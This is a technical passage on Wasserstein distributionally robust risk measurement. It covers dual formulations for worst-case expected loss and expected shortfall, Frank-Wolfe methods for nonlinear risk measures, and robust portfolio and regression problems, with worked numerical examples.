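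The loss on a portfolio of options on many different stocks cannot be written as a function of a single weighted sum of the risk factors. For such losses, the one-dimensional ball gives only an upper bound on the worst-case risk when $p>1$, and an exact answer requires solving the dual of the full multivariate problem.

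## Computing the worst case from data by duality

When no one-dimensional reduction is exact, the adversary must choose a joint distribution of all the risk factors. But if the reference distribution is a sample, this choice among infinitely many distributions reduces to a search for one number.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the observed values of the risk factors, each with probability $1/N$, and let $f$ be the loss. A transport plan spreads the mass of each observation over one or more destinations. Write $Q_i$ for the distribution of the destinations of the mass that starts at $x_i$. The worst-case expected loss is then

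$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int f\,dQ_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int\|z-x_i\|^p\,Q_i(dz)\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Only the budget $\varepsilon^p$ links the observations to each other. Suppose the adversary may exceed the budget but pays a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of transport cost, and receives $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ in advance. A plan within the budget costs her no more than she received, so this arrangement cannot leave her worse off. She can also now treat each observation separately and send it wherever the loss, net of transport, is largest. So for every $\lambda\ge0$,

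$$\sup_{F:\,W_p\le\varepsilon}E_F[f]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[f(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|^p\big].$$

The dual problem is to minimise the right-hand side over $\lambda$. The right-hand side is convex in $\lambda$, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum whenever the inner maxima can be computed.

Strong duality means that this minimum equals the worst-case expected loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for $p=1$ and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt proved it for every order $p\ge1$ and any reference distribution with a finite $p$-th moment. They require the loss to take the higher value wherever it jumps and to grow no faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Blanchet and Murthy with extending the theory to continuous risk factors. Blanchet and Murthy suggested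 asymmetric transport costs, which would let a modeller assign a lower transport cost to a rise in claims than to a fall.

### Where each observation goes

The proof by Gao and Kleywegt constructs the worst-case distribution, or a sequence that approaches it. Let $\lambda^*$ minimise the dual, and suppose first that every inner problem has a maximiser at a finite distance. The derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon^p$ minus the average transport cost of the maximisers. If an observation has several maximisers, a $\lambda$ slightly below $\lambda^*$ would select the farthest and a $\lambda$ slightly above it the nearest. Since $\lambda^*$ is a minimum, the average transport cost is at least $\varepsilon^p$ for the farthest maximisers and at most $\varepsilon^p$ for the nearest.

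We first send every observation to its nearest maximiser, then switch the observations one at a time to their farthest maximisers. During one of these switches the total transport cost reaches the budget $\varepsilon^p$, and splitting that observation between its two maximisers makes the cost exactly $\varepsilon^p$. The resulting plan attains every inner maximum and uses the whole budget, so its expected loss equals the dual value. The resulting distribution has at most $N+1$ points because the plan splits at most one observation.

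If the loss is concave, the observation does not need to be split. Moving all of it to the average of its two destinations has no higher transport cost, and the loss there is at least the average of the two losses.

Before these results, the best available method searched directly for the positions of the points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that this problem is non-convex, and that the search took considerable computation and could miss the true worst case.

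### Three observations

Consider an insurer who covers two kinds of claim and pays the part of each above a deductible of 1:

$$f(z)=\max\{z_1-1,0\}+\max\{z_2-1,0\}.$$

She has three observations, $(2,\,1.5)$, $(0.7,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.2)$. They lead to payments of 1.5, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5. The distance is Euclidean, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

The squared distance is a sum over the two claims, so the adversary can treat each claim separately. Leaving a claim of $x$ alone gives a payment of $\max\{x-1,0\}$. If she pushes it into the range where the insurer pays, the best move is up by $1/(2\lambda)$, which gives $x-1+1/(4\lambda)$ net of transport. The better option is therefore worth $\max\{0,\,x-1+1/(4\lambda)\}$, and the dual objective is

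$$0.25\lambda+\frac13\sum_{i,j}\max\Big\{0,\ x_{ij}-1+\frac1{4\lambda}\Big\}.$$

When $\lambda$ is just above $5/6$, the adversary moves only the two claims in the first observation, at an average transport cost of 0.24, which is below the budget of 0.25. When $\lambda$ is just below $5/6$, she also moves the claim of 0.7, and the average transport cost jumps to 0.36, which exceeds the budget. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda^*=5/6$, where each claim that moves rises by 0.6 and the adversary splits the second observation.

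| Observation | Destination | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,1.5)$ | $(2.6,\,2.1)$ | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| $(0.7,\,0)$ | $(0.7,\,0)$ | 11/36 | 0 |
| $(0.7,\,0)$ | $(1.3,\,0)$ | 1/36 | 0.3 |
| $(0,\,0.2)$ | $(0,\,0.2)$ | 1/3 | 0 |

The worst-case mean is 0.908, and the dual gives the same value, $0.25\times5/6+2.1/3$. The dual variable, $5/6$, is also the rate at which the worst-case mean rises with the adversary's budget $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon^2$ rises from 0.25 to 0.26, the worst-case mean rises by $0.01\times5/6$, or about 0.008.

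The bounds from the one-dimensional reduction are much less informative here. The loss has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$, so the upper bound is $0.5+0.5\sqrt2\approx1.21$. Neither claim enters the loss linearly, so the lower bound is the sample mean, 0.5.

### When the mass escapes

The growth rate of the loss,

$$\kappa=\limsup_{\|z\|\to\infty}\frac{f(z)}{\|z\|^p},$$

determines which prices are worth trying. If $\lambda$ is below $\kappa$, the loss eventually outgrows the transport cost and every inner maximum is infinite. If $\lambda$ is above $\kappa$, transport eventually costs more than it adds, so each inner problem has a maximiser at a finite distance. A worst-case distribution therefore exists whenever $\lambda^*>\kappa$. In the example $\kappa=0$, because a piecewise-linear loss grows more slowly than the squared distance.

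Mass can escape to infinity when $\lambda^*=\kappa$, as it does at $p=1$ in the earlier example of a single claim of 0 with a deductible of 1. There $\kappa=1$, and for any $\lambda\ge 1$ the adversary does best by leaving the claim at 0, which gives a value of 0. The dual objective is then $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is smallest at $\lambda^*=1$. But leaving the claim at 0 uses none of the budget, and at $\lambda^*=1$ moving it any finite distance gives a value below 0, so no distribution attains the worst case of $\varepsilon$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that at $p=1$ a worst-case distribution exists if the support is bounded or the loss is concave.

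If $\kappa$ is infinite, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius, and Gao and Kleywegt prove that the dual is infinite too. At radius zero, the worst case is the sample average, but the dual may still be infinite.

### A finite program for piecewise-linear losses

Let the loss be the maximum of $K$ linear pieces, $f(z)=\max_k\{a_k\cdot z+b_k\}$, and let the factors satisfy known limits $Cz\le d$, for instance that no price is negative. At $p=1$ each inner maximum can be replaced by a few inequalities. For observation $i$ and piece $k$, the adversary solves

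$$\sup_{z:\,Cz\le d}\ \big[a_k\cdot z+b_k-\lambda\|z-x_i\|\big].$$

Put multipliers $\gamma_{ik}\ge0$ on the limits and write $z=x_i+y$. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$a_k\cdot x_i+b_k+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(d-Cx_i)+(a_k-C^\top\gamma_{ik})\cdot y-\lambda\|y\|.$$

If the dual norm of $a_k-C^\top\gamma_{ik}$ is at most $\lambda$, the best $y$ is zero and the last two terms vanish. Otherwise the maximum is infinite. The worst-case expected loss is thus the value of the program

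$$\min_{\lambda,\,s,\,\gamma\ge0}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_i s_i$$

subject, for all $i$ and $k$, to

$$a_k\cdot x_i+b_k+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(d-Cx_i)\le s_i,\qquad \|a_k-C^\top\gamma_{ik}\|_*\le\lambda.$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive this program and note that it is linear when the distance is the sum of the moves or the largest move. The vector $d-Cx_i$ measures how much room observation $i$ has before each limit. Without limits, the multipliers disappear and $\lambda$ is the largest dual norm among the slopes, so the worst case is the sample average plus $\varepsilon$ times that norm.

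For the insurer, let the distance be the sum of the moves. Without limits on the claims, her worst-case mean is $0.5+0.5=1$. If no claim can exceed 2.2, the solution is $\lambda=0.8$ and $s=(1.68,\,0,\,0)$, with a value of $0.8\times0.5+1.68/3=0.96$. The adversary raises both claims in the first observation to 2.2, which uses 0.3 of the budget of 0.5, and uses the rest to move 40 per cent of the second observation's probability from 0.7 to 2.2. That move adds 1.2 to the payment over a distance of 1.5, which gives $\lambda=1.2/1.5=0.8$.

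The number of pieces can become a problem. The insurer's loss has four (neither claim above the deductible, only the first, only the second, or both), and with $m$ kinds of claim it would have $2^m$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this growth when the loss and the distance are both sums over the same separate groups of factors. With $T$ groups of $K$ pieces each, the number of constraints is then proportional to $NKT$ instead of $NK^T$. They have no such remedy for some two-stage problems, in which a second decision is made after the uncertainty resolves. If the factors enter the constraints on that second decision, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

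The pieces can also be concave instead of linear, which covers the purchased call options in the experiment of Tam and Pesenti. A call's payoff is convex in the stock price, so the loss from holding calls is concave. The investor's total loss is a single concave piece, however many stocks she holds. Each inner problem is therefore a concave maximisation that standard software can solve.

### Expected Shortfall

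ES is not an expectation, but Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it is a minimum of expectations:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}E\big[(X-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The derivative in $t$ is $1-P(X>t)/(1-\alpha)$, which changes sign at the $\alpha$-quantile, so VaR is a minimising threshold. If the minimum over $t$ can go outside the maximum over distributions, the dual applies to the expectation inside, and

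$$\sup_F\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\min_{t,\,\lambda\ge0}\Big\{t+\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_i\sup_z\Big[\frac{(f(z)-t)_+}{1-\alpha}-\lambda\|z-x_i\|^p\Big]\Big\}.$$

Exchanging a minimum and a maximum can raise the value, so this step needs justification. The objective is convex in $t$ and linear in the distribution, and mixtures of distributions in the ball stay in the ball. A minimax theorem therefore permits the exchange if $t$ ranges over a closed, bounded interval. A transport plan within the budget moves at most $(\varepsilon/R)^p$ of the mass farther than $R$. If $R is large enough that this share is below both $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, then for every distribution in the ball, the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss lies between the smallest and largest losses within $R$ of the data. These bounds are finite for a continuous loss, and restricting $t$ to the interval between them does not change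 the value.

For the insurer at level $2/3$, the sample ES is the largest payment, 1.5. With the Euclidean distance, $p=2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and no cap on claims, the optimal $\lambda$ at threshold $t=1$ is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. Only the first observation has a positive inner maximum, 3.34. The total is $1+0.61+1.11=2.72$, and no other threshold gives less. The adversary raises both claims in the first observation by 0.61 and leaves the other observations unchanged. The one-dimensional upper bound is also 2.72. It was far too high for the mean, but it is exact for ES at this level because both claims in the worst third of outcomes already exceed the deductible, so the insurer pays any increase in full.

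If $f$ has $K$ linear pieces, the ES program has $K+1$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this program to choose among ten assets, minimising the mean loss plus ten times ES at level 0.8. They put the threshold outside the maximum over distributions and treat it as one more decision variable. With $p=1$ and the sum of the moves as distance, this gives a linear program with two pieces per observation, which they solve for samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations.

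Other spectral measures need more thresholds. If the weight $\psi$ rises in $J$ steps, the measure is a weighted sum of the mean and $J$ values of ES, each with its own threshold. A weight that rises continuously would need infinitely many thresholds.

### Where the method breaks

The dual relies on the objective being a sum over observations. Once the multiplier on the Wasserstein constraint is fixed, the worst destination for each observation can be found separately. For a general risk measure, the effect of moving an observation depends on its rank, and therefore on where all the others move. ES avoids this problem because a fixed threshold replaces the rank.

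VaR is not a minimum of expectations, but its worst case can be computed from the worst-case probability of a closed set of bad outcomes. An observation at distance $d_i$ from the set contributes at most 1, so the adversary should move the nearest observations first until the budget runs out, as Gao and Kleywegt observe. In the example, let the bad outcomes be those in which at least one claim reaches the deductible. The three observations are 0, 0.3 and 0.8 away, so moving all of them into the set requires a budget of $(0.09+0.64)/3\approx0.243$. The available budget is 0.25, so the worst-case probability is 1, compared with $1/3$ in the sample.

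As with a single loss, worst-case upper VaR is the highest level to which the adversary can raise a share $1-\alpha$ of the outcomes within the budget. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that share consists of the first observation and half of the second. Moving that half from a claim of 0.7 to one of 1.92 uses the whole budget, so upper VaR rises from 0 to 0.92.

This procedure doesn't extend to RVaR or to distortions that overweight both extremes. If the weight decreases anywhere, the measure is not concave in the distribution, so a mixture of two distributions can have a lower risk than the average of their risks. The minimum and maximum then can't be exchanged, and a search that raises the risk step by step can stop before it reaches the worst distribution.

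### Risks that are concave but not linear in the distribution

Spectral risk measures, the variance and the entropic risk measure are all concave in the distribution. For such measures, *Nonlinear Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) replaces the single dual problem with a sequence of dual problems. It adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective and moves part of the way towards the maximiser.

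Let $R(P)$ be the risk under the distribution $P$. Its directional derivative towards another distribution $Q$ is

$$dR(P;Q)=\lim_{\gamma\downarrow0}\frac{R\big(P+\gamma(Q-P)\big)-R(P)}{\gamma}.$$

If $R(P)=r(E_P[L])$ for a vector of functions $L$ and a smooth concave $r$, this derivative is $\nabla r(E_P[L])\cdot(E_Q[L]-E_P[L])$. It depends on $Q$ only through the expectation of a fixed function, so maximising it over the ball is a worst-case expectation problem. Starting from a distribution $P_0$ in the ball, such as the sample, each step of the algorithm does the following:

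1. Find a distribution $Q_k$ in the ball that maximises $dR(P_k;Q)$, at least approximately.
2. Set $P_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)P_k+\gamma_kQ_k$, with $\gamma_k=2/(k+2)$.

The new distribution is a mixture of two members of the ball, so it stays in the ball. Ordinary gradient methods would have to project back onto the ball after each step, which can be as hard as the original problem.

For the variance, the function in the first step is the squared distance from the current mean. With the five losses from earlier sections, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary's best response stretches the losses away from their mean of 1.9 and leaves the mean unchanged. Since $\gamma_0=1$, the algorithm moves fully to the stretched distribution, and the variance rises from 1.64 to 3.17, which is already the exact worst case, $(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2$.

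The method can be applied to risk measures with rank-dependent weights, such as the expected value of the larger of two draws. The linear approximation of this measure at $P$ is the expectation of the function $2E[(x-Y)_+]$ of $x$, where $Y$ is a loss drawn from $P$. The function's slope at $x$ is twice the probability under $P$ of a loss of at most $x$, so $u$ in the weight $2u$ is the rank of $x$ in the current distribution. The first step moves the five losses to 0.14, 1.28, 2.42, 3.70 and 4.20 and raises the risk from 2.62 to 3.190, compared with the exact worst case of 3.197.

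### The convergence guarantee

The guarantee requires a limit on how quickly the derivative can change. Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani call $R$ $C$-smooth if, for all $P$ and $Q$ in the ball and $P_\gamma=P+\gamma(Q-P)$,

$$dR(P_\gamma;P)+dR(P;P_\gamma)\le C\gamma^2.$$

Unlike earlier versions of the algorithm for probability distributions, this condition does not involve a norm on the space of distributions. Let $R^*$ be the worst-case risk and suppose that the algorithm solves step 1 to within $\delta C\gamma_k$. Smoothness and concavity give

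$$R^*-R(P_{k+1})\le(1-\gamma_k)\big(R^*-R(P_k)\big)+\gamma_k^2C(1+\delta),$$

and induction on $k$ then yields

$$R^*-R(P_k)\le\frac{4C(1+\delta)}{k+2}.$$

This bound can be very cautious. For the larger of two draws, $C$ is at most $4\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only after about 800 steps, even though the error was already that small after the first step. A better stopping rule uses the largest value of $dR(P_k;Q)$ over $Q$ in the ball. The algorithm already computes this value, and by concavity the remaining error can't exceed it.

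ES does not satisfy the smoothness condition, because a small change in the distribution can make the best threshold jump, which changes the derivative abruptly. The program with an explicit threshold is therefore the better choice for ES.

Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani also use the algorithm to find the decision. At each step they choose the best decision for the current distribution, then update the distribution against that decision. If the risk is strongly convex in the decision and its derivatives are regular enough, the method finds a saddle point to within tolerance $\eta$ in a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$. Without strong convexity, they add a small quadratic penalty on the decision, and the number of steps grows like $1/\eta^2$.

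### Problem sizes and limits

The experiments in *Nonlinear Distributionally Robust Optimization* are modest in size. The larger one minimises entropic risk over 250 assets with 500 observations, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. It treats the assets as independent and adds up their separate risks, so each step splits into 250 one-dimensional problems with explicit solutions. A portfolio of dependent assets would be considerably harder to optimise. The experiment uses a transport cost that grows exponentially with distance, because the worst-case entropic risk would be infinite at any finite order $p$.

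The other experiment minimises the variance of 25 assets using 50 observations, with returns restricted to a known ellipsoid. Each step requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints, here one per observation. Without the ellipsoid, the closed form for the standard deviation applies at $p=2$, so no iteration is needed.

Convergence slowed in both experiments as the radius grew. A large ball contains distributions under which some portfolios have almost no variance, so the problem loses its strong convexity. At a radius of 1.5 in the variance problem, a quadratic penalty with coefficient 1 brought the computed bounds within 1 per cent of their final values in fewer than 20 steps. With a coefficient of 0.1, the lower bound was still 3.5 per cent away after 60 steps. The stronger penalty barely affected the portfolio's worst-case variance, which was 0.1174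 instead of 0.1173.

Memory can also become a constraint, because each step may add points to the distribution. Sheriff and Mohajerin Esfahani avoid this for the variance by storing only the mean and the matrix of second moments. The larger of two draws cannot be summarised this way, so the algorithm must keep the growing distribution or approximate it.

For expected losses and ES, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of observations and pieces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that only the transport budget links the observations in the adversary's problem, so a large sample can be divided among many processors. Dividing the sample does not help when the inner problem for a single observation is non-convex, as it can be when the loss is a neural network.

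## Choosing the decision once the worst case is known

After solving the inner problem, the decision maker only has to choose the decision with the lowest worst-case risk. Robustness changes her choice only if the worst case adds more risk to some decisions than to others.

### When the penalty is the same for every decision

With an output ball of fixed radius and a weight $\psi$ that never decreases, the outer problem is

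$$\min_a\big[\rho(G_a)+\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q\big]=\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q+\min_a\rho(G_a).$$

The penalty does not depend on $a$, so at every radius the decision-maker makes the same decision as she would if she trusted her model completely. The robust calculation only increases the risk she reports. Coache and Jaimungal found this problem with their trading policies and changed the ambiguity set because of it.

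The result requires a finite $\|\psi\|_q$, the same radius, order and weight for every decision, and risk as the objective. If the decision maker minimises cost subject to a limit on worst-case risk, the penalty tightens the limit and can rule out decisions that meet it under the model alone. An additive penalty isn't strictly necessary. The worst-case variance, $(\sigma+\varepsilon)^2$, exceeds the nominal variance by an amount that depends on the decision, but the order of the decisions is the same under both.

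Suppose she can either accept the five losses of the running example, whose ES at level 0.6 is 3.25, or pay 3.3 for full insurance. Without robustness, she accepts the losses. An output ball with $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ adds 0.79 to the ES of each option, which gives 4.04 and 4.09, so she still accepts the losses. The difference is 0.05 at every radius.

There are several ways to make robustness matter here:

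- **An input ball.** The cost of full insurance does not depend on the risk factor, so only the uninsured loss gets a penalty. She buys insurance at any radius above about 0.03.
- **A radius that depends on the decision.** She can set a smaller radius for the insurance because the contract fixes what she pays. In problems with several periods, the radius can also depend on the state she is in.
- **A restricted adversary.** Coache and Jaimungal require the adversary to keep the mean and variance of the reference distribution. A sure loss then cannot change at all, while ES for the five losses rises to 3.45, so she buys insurance. Fixing only the mean does not help, because it lowers the penalty to 0.61 for both options.
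- **A non-convex measure.** Suppose that she uses upper VaR at level 0.6 and the insurance costs 3.1. Nominal VaR is 3 without insurance, so she accepts the risk. The worst cases are 4.00 without insurance and 3.89 with it, so the robust choice is to insure. Nominal VaR takes no account of the loss of 3.5, but this loss makes it cheaper for the adversary to lift the whole tail to 4.

### Portfolios and the norm penalty

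For a portfolio with weights $w$ and an input ball around the asset losses $X$, the projection identity gives a one-dimensional ball of radius $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The investor therefore minimises

$$\rho(w\cdot X)+\varepsilon\,\|\psi\|_q\,\|w\|_*.$$

This penalty usually depends on the decision. An exception occurs when distance is measured by the largest move in any one asset. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every fully invested portfolio without short positions, so robustness again doesn't change which of these portfolios is best.

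An elliptical reference distribution, such as a multivariate normal or Student $t$, makes the first term explicit too. Every portfolio loss then has the same shape up to location and scale:

$$w\cdot X\ \text{ is distributed as }\ w\cdot\mu+s_w Z,\qquad s_w=\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}=\|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|_2,$$

where $Z$ is a standardised symmetric variable. A distortion risk measure shifts and scales with the loss, so with the Euclidean distance the objective becomes

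$$w\cdot\mu+\rho(Z)\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|_2+\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q\|w\|_2.$$

The coefficient $\rho(Z)$ is not negative, because a non-decreasing weight gives at least the mean of $Z$, which is zero. Liu, Wang and Wang replace each norm with a variable that bounds it from above:

$$\min_{w,t,s}\ w\cdot\mu+\rho(Z)\,t+\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q\,s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Sigma^{1/2}w\|_2\le t,\quad \|w\|_2\le s,$$

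together with the investor's own constraints on $w$. Since a larger $t$ or $s$ never lowers the objective, the solver can take both bounds to be equal to the norms. The result is a second-order cone program: a linear objective with constraints that keep a norm below a linear expression. Solvers handle such programs efficiently, and robustness has added only one variable and one cone.

Minimising the worst-case ES of a sample is still a linear program when $p=1$ and distance is the sum of the moves. Pflug and colleagues take the usual program for minimising ES and add a single variable for the largest weight, multiplied by $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

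### Two assets at three radii

An investor divides her money between two assets with independent, normally distributed losses. Both have mean zero, and their standard deviations are 10 and 20 per cent. She minimises ES at level 0.95, for which $\rho(Z)\approx2.06$ and $\|\psi\|_2=1/\sqrt{0.05}\approx4.47$. With $p=2$ and the Euclidean distance, her objective is

$$2.06\sqrt{100w_1^2+400w_2^2}+4.47\,\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2},\qquad w_1+w_2=1.$$

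| Radius (percentage points) | Best weights | ES under the model | Worst-case ES | Worst-case ES of the 80/20 portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 0.64, 0.36 | 19.9 | 52.7 | 55.3 |

Changing the portfolio helps little. At a radius of 10, the worst-case ES of the original portfolio is 36.9 above its nominal value, and switching to the portfolio with the lowest worst-case ES reduces that gap by only 2.6. Most of the penalty is unavoidable because even equal weights have a Euclidean norm of 0.71.

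A more cautious investor buys more of the volatile asset because the Euclidean distance treats an error of one percentage point as equally plausible for both assets. She therefore worries mainly about the asset she holds most of. If she thinks errors are likely to be proportional to volatility, she can divide each asset's move by its standard deviation before measuring the distance. The dual norm then equals the portfolio's standard deviation, and the best weights are 80/20 at every radius.

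### The equal-weight limit

For any weights that sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $1=\sum_i w_i\le\sqrt N\,\|w\|_2$, with equality only when each weight is $1/N$. Any other portfolio therefore has a larger penalty, and the difference grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while any advantage it has in nominal risk stays fixed. Equal weights therefore have a lower worst-case risk than that portfolio once the radius is large enough. Pflug and colleagues use this comparison to prove that the optimal portfolio converges to equal weights for a broad class of convex risk measures.

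With the Euclidean norm, the optimal portfolio usually approaches equal weights as the radius grows, but doesn't reach them. In the two-asset example it is still 54/46 at a radius of 50. Near equal weights, a small change of size $\delta$ raises the norm only in proportion to $\delta^2$, but can lower the nominal risk in proportion to $\delta$. When the distance is the sum of the moves, the penalty depends on the largest weight. Any change of size $\delta$ away from equal weights raises the largest weight by at least $\delta/(N-1)$, so a finite radius is enough to make equal weights optimal.

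Pflug and colleagues tested both cases on 151 weekly returns of seven indices of shares, bonds, gold and property, from January 2007 to October 2010. For ES at $p=1$, equal weights became optimal at a radius of 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which their theorem guarantees this. For the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation at $p=2$, the weights came close to equal at small radii but did not seem to become exactly equal.

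Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the same limit for their portfolios based on the mean and ES. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) derives it for a larger set of distributions, which restricts only how far the mean and covariance can move. There too, robustness amounts to a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights.

Pflug and colleagues offer the result as a rational explanation for why many people split their savings evenly, and for why this simple rule does well against more sophisticated ones. They do not recommend the rule in general. The explanation depends on the assumptions behind the ball, and other equally reasonable assumptions give different portfolios. If the investor may hold cash whose return the adversary cannot change, she holds only cash when the radius is large. If the distance is scaled by the full covariance matrix, her portfolio approaches the one with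 the lowest variance as the radius grows.

Limits on the possible returns also change the best decision. In *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, Hsieh and Gan (2026) consider an investor without short positions who maximises expected utility when each asset's return has a known lower and upper bound. Once the radius exceeds the largest distance between two possible return vectors, the ball contains every distribution within the bounds. In the worst case, every return then equals its lower bound, so the investor puts everything into the asset with the highest lower bound. If all the lower bounds are the same, every portfolio is equally good.

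In an experiment with 476 assets, they chose a portfolio each month from January 2021 to December 2025, using the previous month's daily returns and a logarithmic utility. The portfolio based on the sample alone gained 518 per cent, with an annual volatility of 46 per cent. At a radius of 0.01, the gain was 364 per cent and the volatility 29 per cent. This radius gave the best Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility), 1.11, compared with 0.95 for the sample-based portfolio. At a radius of 1, the gain was 81 per cent, almost the same as the 83 per cent from buying equal amounts and holding them.

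These returns are weak evidence for a radius of 0.01. The Sharpe ratio does not change smoothly with the radius (it was only 0.76 at 0.001), and the experiment covers a single five-year period. Hsieh and Gan also selected stocks with complete price records up to the end of that period, and they present the experiment as a test of repeated computation rather than of an investment strategy. The experiment is convincing as a computational test because the average solution took 0.065 seconds on a laptop.

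Pflug and Pohl point out that investors can often estimate the distribution of each asset's return accurately. If the adversary can change only the dependence between assets and not these distributions, the worst case for a portfolio without short positions is that all the losses rise and fall together. The portfolio's ES is then the weighted average of the assets' own ES. If the ball is large enough to include this case, the best portfolio holds only the asset with the lowest ES, the opposite of the equal-weight result. In the two-asset example, this is the less volatile asset.

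### Non-convex measures

For a non-convex distortion risk measure with an elliptical reference, one function of a single variable is enough for the whole portfolio problem. Let $S(\delta)$ be the worst-case risk of the standardised variable $Z$ over a ball of radius $\delta$. Liu, Wang and Wang show that the worst-case risk of a portfolio is

$$V(w)=w\cdot\mu+s_w\,S\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{s_w}\right).$$

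The investor can therefore calculate $S$ once, by isotonic projection on a grid of radii, and look up the value for each portfolio.

She can also avoid searching through all portfolios. Where the measure has a weight function, the risk is linear in the quantile function and the ball is convex, so $S$ is concave. Each tangent to $S$ then lies on or above it, which gives

$$s_w S\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{s_w}\right)=\min_{\delta>0}\Big\{\big[S(\delta)-\delta S'(\delta)\big]s_w+\varepsilon S'(\delta)\|w\|_*\Big\}.$$

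If $\delta$ is fixed, the norm is Euclidean and $\rho(Z)\ge0$, the portfolio problem is again a second-order cone program. Only a one-dimensional search over $\delta$ remains.

Liu, Wang and Wang test the choice on three assets with normally distributed losses. The mean losses are 0.080, 0.075 and 0.070, the standard deviations are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32, and each pair has a correlation of 0.3. The distortion is the mirror image of Tversky and Kahneman's, again with $\gamma=0.7$, so it overweights both extremes. They use $p=2$ and the Euclidean distance, and set the radius to $c$ times the square root of the sum of the variances, which is about 0.040 at $c=0.10$.

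The comparison covers 20,301 portfolios under three objectives: the exact worst-case risk, the explicit approximation, and the worst case of the concave envelope. The last two columns of the table show how much the exact worst-case risk increases when the portfolio is chosen with a simpler objective.

| $c$ | Exact weights | Approximate weights | Envelope weights | Loss, approximation | Loss, envelope |
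|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.655, 0.260, 0.085 | 0.655, 0.260, 0.085 | 0.750, 0.215, 0.035 | 0 | 0.000212 |
| 0.10 | 0.405, 0.350, 0.245 | 0.385, 0.355, 0.260 | 0.525, 0.330, 0.145 | 0.000028 | 0.001307 |
| 0.20 | 0.375, 0.345, 0.280 | 0.320, 0.340, 0.340 | 0.450, 0.345, 0.205 | 0.000592 | 0.001126 |

The exact portfolio weights move quickly towards equality. Under a symmetric model, the extra weight on the best outcomes nearly cancels the extra weight on the worst, so each unit of standard deviation adds only about 0.13 to the nominal risk, and even a small norm penalty is large by comparison. The envelope removes the extra weight on the best outcomes, so each unit of standard deviation adds more to the risk and its portfolio stays closer to the least volatile asset.

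The envelope portfolio at $c=0.10$ has 12 percentage points more in the first asset than the exact one, yet its worst-case risk is only about 1 per cent higher. Near the minimum, the objective changes little between quite different portfolios. There is also a general bound. Write $w^*$ for the best portfolio, $\hat w$ for the envelope's choice, and $V_{h^*}$ for the envelope objective. Since the envelope overstates the risk by at most $g\,s_w$, where $g$ is the gap between the two measures for $Z$,

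$$V(\hat w)\le V_{h^*}(\hat w)\le V_{h^*}(w^*)\le V(w^*)+g\,s_{w^*}.$$

An overstatement shared by all portfolios does no harm to the choice, so the actual loss can be much smaller than this bound.

The explicit approximation does better than the envelope in all three rows, but its advantage at $c=0.20$ is less than half that at $c=0.10$. For three assets there is little reason to use either, because tabulating $S$ takes little computation. The approximations would be more useful if each portfolio had a differently shaped loss distribution, since the investor would then need a separate projection for each one.

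A second experiment minimises the distance between the 25 and 75 per cent quantiles, a measure whose distortion jumps and is not monotone. At $c=0.05$, replacing each quantile with an average over a range of width 0.05 gave the same weights as the exact objective (0.690, 0.260 and 0.050) and the same value to six decimal places.

### Regularised regression and classification

A regression that predicts $Y$ by $\beta\cdot X+s$ has the error $Y-\beta\cdot X-s$, which is linear in the data, just as a portfolio loss is linear in returns. The coefficients take the place of the portfolio weights. For the mean absolute error, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of any order is

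$$E\,|Y-\beta\cdot X-s|+\varepsilon\,\|(\beta,-1)\|_*.$$

Statisticians add such penalties to stop a regression from fitting noise, which is called regularisation. Here the penalty arises because the adversary can move the data. If she can move only the predictors, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. When distance is measured by the largest change in any predictor, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lasso uses this penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm, which ridge regression squares.

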